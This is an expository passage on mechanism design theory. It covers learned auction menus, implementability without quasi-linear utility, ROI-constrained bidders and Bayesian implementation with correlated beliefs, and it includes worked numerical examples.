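Menu search has been more decisive as a source of conjectures that people then prove. *Selling Multiple Items to a Unit-Demand Buyer via Automated Mechanism Design* (2025) considers a buyer who wants only one of several goods. Numerical solutions suggested that charging the same price for every good was optimal for a class of distributions that includes the uniform distribution, and a short duality argument proved it. For two goods with values uniform between 0 and 1, that price is 1/√3, about 0.577.

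No fast method is likely to find an exactly optimal auction in general. *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (Liu, Liu and Wang, 2026) proves that the problem is #P-hard even for one buyer whose values for all goods are independent draws from the same finite list. That is, it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. In the paper's hard cases, the best mechanism sells all the goods together at one of two known prices, and the difficulty is deciding which. But the paper gives an explicit optimal auction for any number of buyers and goods when each good has only two possible values.

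With several bidders, each bidder's menu can depend on the others' reports, but the bidders' combined choices may then require more of a good than exists. *GemNet* (2024) learns such menus and then adjusts their prices to prevent this, so the resulting auction is exactly truthful. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) cites more recent work that extends menu-based design to large sets of possible bundles. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (2026) instead trains networks on the dual problem, whose solutions give upper bounds on the revenue of any truthful auction. The best possible revenue lies between the revenue from a learned menu and such an upper bound, even when the optimal auction is unknown.

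## Payments when utility is not linear in money or beliefs depend on type

In Rochet's proof, the payments cancel around a cycle because a type's willingness to pay for a different outcome does not depend on how much she already pays. The proof still works if some types value each unit of money more than others do, since we can divide each type's utility by that value. It fails when willingness to pay changes with the payment, for example because the buyer is short of cash.

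The Bayesian reduction to one agent fails when an agent's beliefs about the others vary with her type. A designer can use these differences to implement rules that violate cyclical monotonicity.

### Fees for market stalls

Suppose a city allocates market stalls and can charge fees to everyone, including people without a stall. A hobbyist who pays p has utility 20 − p with a stall and −p without one. A trader with a stall needs cash for stock, which doubles the value of money to her. She has utility 60 − 2p with a stall and −p without one.

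The city wants to give the trader a stall and the hobbyist nothing. If people without a stall pay m, the hobbyist would pay up to m + 20 for a stall, and the trader up to 30 + m/2. Some fee attracts only the trader if m is at most 20. With m = 0, any fee from 20 to 30 works. With m = 30, the hobbyist would pay up to 50 but the trader only 45, so no fee works. The opposite rule, which gives the stall to the hobbyist, is implementable when m is at least 20.

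Adding a constant to all payments can therefore give an agent a reason to lie. Nöldeke and Samuelson (2018), in *The Implementation Duality*, call a rule *strongly implementable* if, for any one type and any utility level, some truthful payments give that type that utility. The city's rule lacks this property, which every implementable rule has when utility is quasi-linear.

Truthfulness can also limit fees before anyone wants to leave. Suppose each person would leave the city if her utility fell below −40. The highest truthful fees are 20 without a stall and 40 with one, which leave both types with a utility of −20. Both would stay at somewhat higher fees, but the city cannot charge more without changing who wants a stall. Nöldeke and Samuelson show that a seller's best mechanism can leave every type strictly better off taking part. With quasi-linear utility, the seller would raise all payments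 until some type was indifferent about taking part.

### A cycle condition without sums

Tian and Hu (2024), in *(Strong) Implementability with Transfer*, extend Rochet's theorem to such preferences. Suppose type s gets utility u from honesty. Since the rule fixes her outcome, u determines her payment, and this payment determines what type t would get by reporting s. Call that amount H(t,s;u). It increases with u, because a higher u means a lower payment for the same outcome. The incentive constraint is

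U(t) ≥ H(t,s;U(s)).

We can apply this constraint repeatedly around a cycle that starts and ends at type a. If a gets utility u, the second type must get at least what she would get by reporting a, the third must get at least what she would get by reporting the second, and so on. The cycle ends with the utility a could get by reporting the last type. The rule is implementable if and only if, for some a and some u, this final utility is at most u for every finite cycle. It is strongly implementable if and only if this holds for every a and every u.

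In the stall example, suppose the hobbyist goes without a stall and gets utility u, so she pays −u. The trader could also get u by going without a stall, so her fee for the stall can be at most 30 − u/2. At that fee, the hobbyist would get u/2 − 10 from the stall. This is at most u when u is at least −20, which is the earlier limit of 20 on m.

With quasi-linear utility, each step adds v(f(s),t) − v(f(s),s) to utility, whatever the value of u. The starting utility therefore cancels, leaving Rochet's sum.

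The theorem requires utility to fall strictly with the payment. It also requires the *possibility of compensation*: a type who can reach a utility level with one outcome and some payment can reach the same level with any other outcome and a suitable payment. It assumes no structure on types or outcomes.

The proof follows Rochet's construction, fixing a's utility at u and giving every other type the highest payment compatible with all chains that start at a. These payments are finite because each type t has a utility level that would let a get exactly u by reporting t. If a chain required a higher utility for t, it would return more than u to a. As in the quasi-linear case, these are the highest truthful payments for a given payment by a.

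### Single crossing and monotone rules

Tian and Hu use the new condition to extend the result on monotone rules. Without quasi-linear utility, single crossing means that if a type prefers a higher outcome to a lower one at given prices, so does every higher type. When types are totally ordered and compensation is possible, single crossing is necessary and sufficient for every non-decreasing rule to be strongly implementable. If outcomes are also totally ordered and higher types strictly prefer the higher outcome even when the lower type is indifferent, a rule is implementable if and only if it is non-decreasing.

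The proof removes types from a cycle one at a time, as in the quasi-linear case. It requires neither derivatives nor continuity, whereas Sinander's envelope approach to general preferences requires both. Preferences in the stall example do not satisfy single crossing under either order of the two types, because the trader is willing to pay more for a stall when m is below 20 and the hobbyist is willing to pay more when m is above 20.

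### Prices and utilities without a linear program

Optimal transport linked utilities and prices through the inequality U(t) + π(a) ≥ v(a,t), which relies on linear utility. Nöldeke and Samuelson replace it with a more general relation. For each outcome a and type t, find the most that t could pay for a and still have utility U(t). The following two statements are then equivalent:

- No type can get more than U(t) from the menu.
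- The price of each outcome is at least the most that any type could pay for it.

This relation is a *Galois connection*. We can compute utilities from prices, and prices from utilities, by taking a maximum each time, even though there is no longer a total value to maximise. Nöldeke and Samuelson assume that the sets of types and outcomes are compact, that utility is continuous, and that for any type, outcome and utility level, some payment gives the type that utility from that outcome. The same relation describes stable matches between buyers and sellers who cannot transfer utility to each other at a fixed rate.

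### When even the constant is fixed

A larger type space can restore simple conditions for incentive compatibility. Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2020), in *Mechanism design without quasilinearity*, study finitely many outcomes and type spaces that contain many kinds of *income effects*. Examples are the set of all preferences under which a richer person leans towards more expensive outcomes, and the set of all such preferences within a given distance of quasi-linear ones, however small that distance. On these type spaces, a mechanism is incentive compatible exactly when it satisfies a monotonicity condition and charges all types the same price for the same outcome.

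They also prove that each implementable rule has only one truthful payment rule, so the designer cannot add a constant to every payment. Suppose a menu offers outcome a for 10 and outcome b for 5. Some type slightly prefers a at these prices but slightly prefers b at 11 and 6, because she then has less money left. The allocation rule assigns her only one outcome, so the two menus cannot both implement it. With quasi-linear utility, raising both prices by the same amount would not change any type's choice.

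### Bidders who require a minimum return

Online advertisers often refuse to pay more than a fixed fraction of the value they receive. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Auction Design with ROI-Constrained Bidders*, model a bidder with a private value v and a private required return r ≥ 1. Her utility is quasi-linear if she pays at most c = v/r per unit of winning probability, and minus infinity if she pays more.

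Zhuang and colleagues describe each type by v and c instead of v and r, and then find two kinds of line on which Myerson's formula still holds. On the diagonal, where c = v, the cap rules out only payments that would leave the bidder with negative utility. On a line with a fixed cap, every bidder can afford what the others on the line get. If Q(v,c) is the probability of winning, the payment is therefore

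P(v,c) = vQ(v,c) − A − B,

where A is the integral of Q(z,z) over z from 0 to c, and B is the integral of Q(z,c) over z from c to v. The allocation rule determines every payment, although types have two dimensions.

For example, suppose a single bidder can buy a half chance of the good for 2, which is 4 per unit of probability, or the good itself for 6. Without a cap, she would choose the half chance if her value were between 4 and 8, and the good if her value were above 8. With a value of 9 and a cap of 5, she can afford only the half chance. On the diagonal, Q is 1/2 from 4 to 5, so A is 1/2. On the line c = 5, Q is 1/2 from 5 to 9, so B is 2. The formula gives 9/2 − 1/2 − 2 = 2, the price of the half chance. With a cap of 7, she buys the good. A and B are then both 3/2, and the formula gives 9 − 3/2 − 3/2 = 6, the price of the good.

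A mechanism is truthful if and only if it satisfies this formula and two other conditions. No bidder's payment per unit may exceed her cap. And a bidder who has a higher value than another and can afford the other's outcome must be at least as likely to win.

In Myerson's lemma, all types take part if the lowest type does. When bidders have budget caps, however, the formula can charge some of them more than they can pay. If the seller gives the good to everyone with a value of at least 6, the formula charges each winner 6, which a bidder with a value of 8 and a cap of 5 cannot pay. The designer therefore has to check the payments against the caps to know whether the allocation rule is feasible.

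### Risk-averse insurance customers

Rochet's theorem can still apply when people are risk averse. *Implementability in Insurance Markets with Adverse Selection* uses Yaari's *dual utility*, under which risk-averse customers give bad outcomes extra weight but value money linearly. If a customer treats a 10% chance of losing 100 as a 20% chance, full cover is worth 20 to her at any premium. The cycle condition still applies because the premium is subtracted from her utility.

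The paper then assumes that types fill an interval, and that higher types are more risk-averse and at least as likely to suffer a loss above any given size. Under some smoothness conditions, a menu of deductibles is implementable exactly when the deductible never rises with type. The premiums that implement it are unique up to a constant.

### Payments tied to a signal

We now return to quasi-linear utility and let beliefs vary with type. The first rule we found impossible to implement gave the good to type 20 and nothing to type 30. Suppose that after the buyer reports, the seller observes a high or low signal, such as a rival's report. Type 20 assigns probability 1/4 to a high signal, and type 30 assigns probability 3/4.

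The seller charges nothing for a report of 30. A buyer who reports 20 gets the good and pays 45 if the signal is high or 5 if it is low.

| | Type 20 | Type 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment after reporting 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Utility from reporting 20 | 5 | −5 |
| Utility from reporting 30 | 0 | 0 |

Both types now prefer to report truthfully. The rule still violates cyclical monotonicity, but the payments no longer cancel around the cycle, because the two types expect to pay different amounts for the same report.

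### Deviations that leave no trace

*Detecting Profitable Deviations* (Rahman 2011) characterises the rules that such payments can implement. A deviation specifies how often each type makes each report. It is *undetectable* if every combination of report and signal occurs as often as under honest reporting. With finitely many types, a rule is implementable if and only if no undetectable deviation raises the agent's average value from outcomes.

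The condition is necessary because an undetectable deviation leaves the average payment unchanged. To show that it is sufficient, Rahman imagines a game in which the agent chooses a deviation, the designer chooses payments, and the agent receives the average gain from deviating. If the designer moves second, she can deter any detectable deviation by charging enough for the combinations of report and signal that it makes more common and paying enough for those it makes rarer. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves does not matter in a finite game, so a single payment rule deters all deviations.

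In the example, if types 20 and 30 swapped reports, reports of 20 would come with a high signal three quarters of the time instead of one quarter, so the designer could detect the swap. Without a signal, the designer can check only how often each report occurs, so types can exchange reports around any cycle without detection. Rahman's condition then becomes cyclical monotonicity.

Kuang, Liu and Wu (2023), in *Generic Bayesian Implementability and Flows*, group each agent's types by their beliefs about the other agents. With finitely many types, a rule is Bayesian implementable if and only if expected values satisfy the cycle condition within each group. Suppose we add a type 40 with the same beliefs as type 30. Type 40 must then win at least as often as type 30, but the seller can treat type 20, whose beliefs differ, in any way.

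To see why only types with the same beliefs matter, treat each type's beliefs as a vector of probabilities. Under an undetectable deviation, the beliefs of the types who make a given report must average to those of the reported type. The longest vector cannot be an average of different vectors that are no longer than it, so only types with exactly those beliefs can report a type with the longest vector. We can set these types aside and repeat the argument for the rest.

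If types are independent, all of an agent's types belong to one group, and the full cycle condition applies. If every type has different beliefs, each group contains one type and imposes no restriction. Kuang and colleagues point out that this second case holds for almost all joint distributions of types, so every rule is implementable for those distributions.

Implementing a rule is easier than capturing all of the agents' surplus. Crémer and McLean showed in the 1980s that a seller can capture all of the surplus if no type's beliefs are a weighted average of other types' beliefs. Rahman gives an example with three types who expect a high signal with probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1. Every deviation is detectable, even though Crémer and McLean's condition fails because the middle type's beliefs are the average of the other two.

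With infinitely many types, detectability is not enough to make a rule implementable. In another of Rahman's examples, types lie between 0 and 1, and type t assigns probability t² to a high signal. Each type t values the outcome of type 0 more than her own by t, and no other misreport changes anyone's value. Every deviation is detectable. But to keep type t honest without tempting type 0, the designer must make a report of t cheaper than a report of 0 by at least 1/t when the signal is high. As t approaches 0, this discount grows without limit, and type 1, who always gets a high signal, will report a very small t to collect it. Rahman proves that, on any type space, a rule is implementable if and only if the gain from a deviation never exceeds a fixed multiple of its effect on the distribution of reports and signals.

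### Large bets and uncertain beliefs

Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that their result puts no limit on the size of the payments. In the example with types 20 and 30, the two incentive constraints require the extra cost of reporting 20 instead of 30 to be higher after a high signal than after a low one, by at least 10 divided by the gap between the two types' probabilities of a high signal. This minimum is 20 when the gap is 1/2 and 1,000 when it is 0.01, for a good worth at most 30. A buyer with little cash could not accept a bet that large, and a risk-averse buyer might refuse it.

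The seller must also know the buyer's beliefs. Suppose type 30 expects a high signal with probability 0.6 instead of the 0.75 the seller assumed. She expects to pay 29 after reporting 20, so she will lie to get the good. If type 20's probability is 0.4 instead of 0.25, she expects to pay 21 and will report 30 to avoid the bet. Albert notes in *Mechanism Design for Correlated Valuations* that mechanisms for correlated values depend especially strongly on information about the distribution.

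Ollár and Penta (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility and Belief Restrictions*, study a designer with partial knowledge of agents' beliefs. They give each type a set of beliefs she might hold and require truthful reporting to be optimal under all of them. Types are single numbers and utility is quasi-linear. Every truthful payment rule then has two parts. The first depends only on values and the allocation rule, and comes from the first-order condition for truthful reporting. The second is a bet on the other agents' types. Under every belief a type might hold, a small misreport must have no first-order effect on the bet's expected payoff.

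Such a bet can make the earlier rule q(t) = 1 − t truthful. With envelope payments alone, type t gains (t − s)²/2 by reporting s. Suppose the seller knows that type t expects a rival's type y to average 1/4 + t/2, but knows nothing else about the buyer's beliefs. The seller adds a bet that pays the buyer 4ys − s² − s for reporting s. Type t expects 2ts − s² from the bet if she reports s and t² if she reports honestly, so misreporting lowers her expected payoff from the bet by (t − s)². This is twice what she gained by misreporting before, so she now does better by (t − s)²/2 if she reports honestly.

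Ollár and Penta prove that this works for any allocation rule in their setting if the designer knows how an agent's expectation of some statistic of the others' types varies with her own type, and if this expectation is nowhere constant in her type. Agents generally keep some surplus, which shrinks as the designer learns more about their beliefs. But if all of an agent's types could hold the same belief, bets cannot help. A rule is then implementable only if the first part of the payment makes it truthful by itself, and expected payments are unique up to a constant.

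A designer who knows nothing about agents' beliefs can require honesty to be an equilibrium whatever those beliefs are. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reviews Bergemann and Morris's result that, with quasi-linear utility and no need to balance the budget, this is possible only if honesty is optimal for each agent when the others report honestly, whatever their types. When agents care only about their own types, this is the dominant-strategy requirement. The survey also describes a related result by Chung and Ely for a seller who knows the distribution of buyers' values but not their beliefs. If the seller judges each mechanism by its revenue under the worst possible beliefs, then under a regularity condition no mechanism does better than the best dominant-strategy one.
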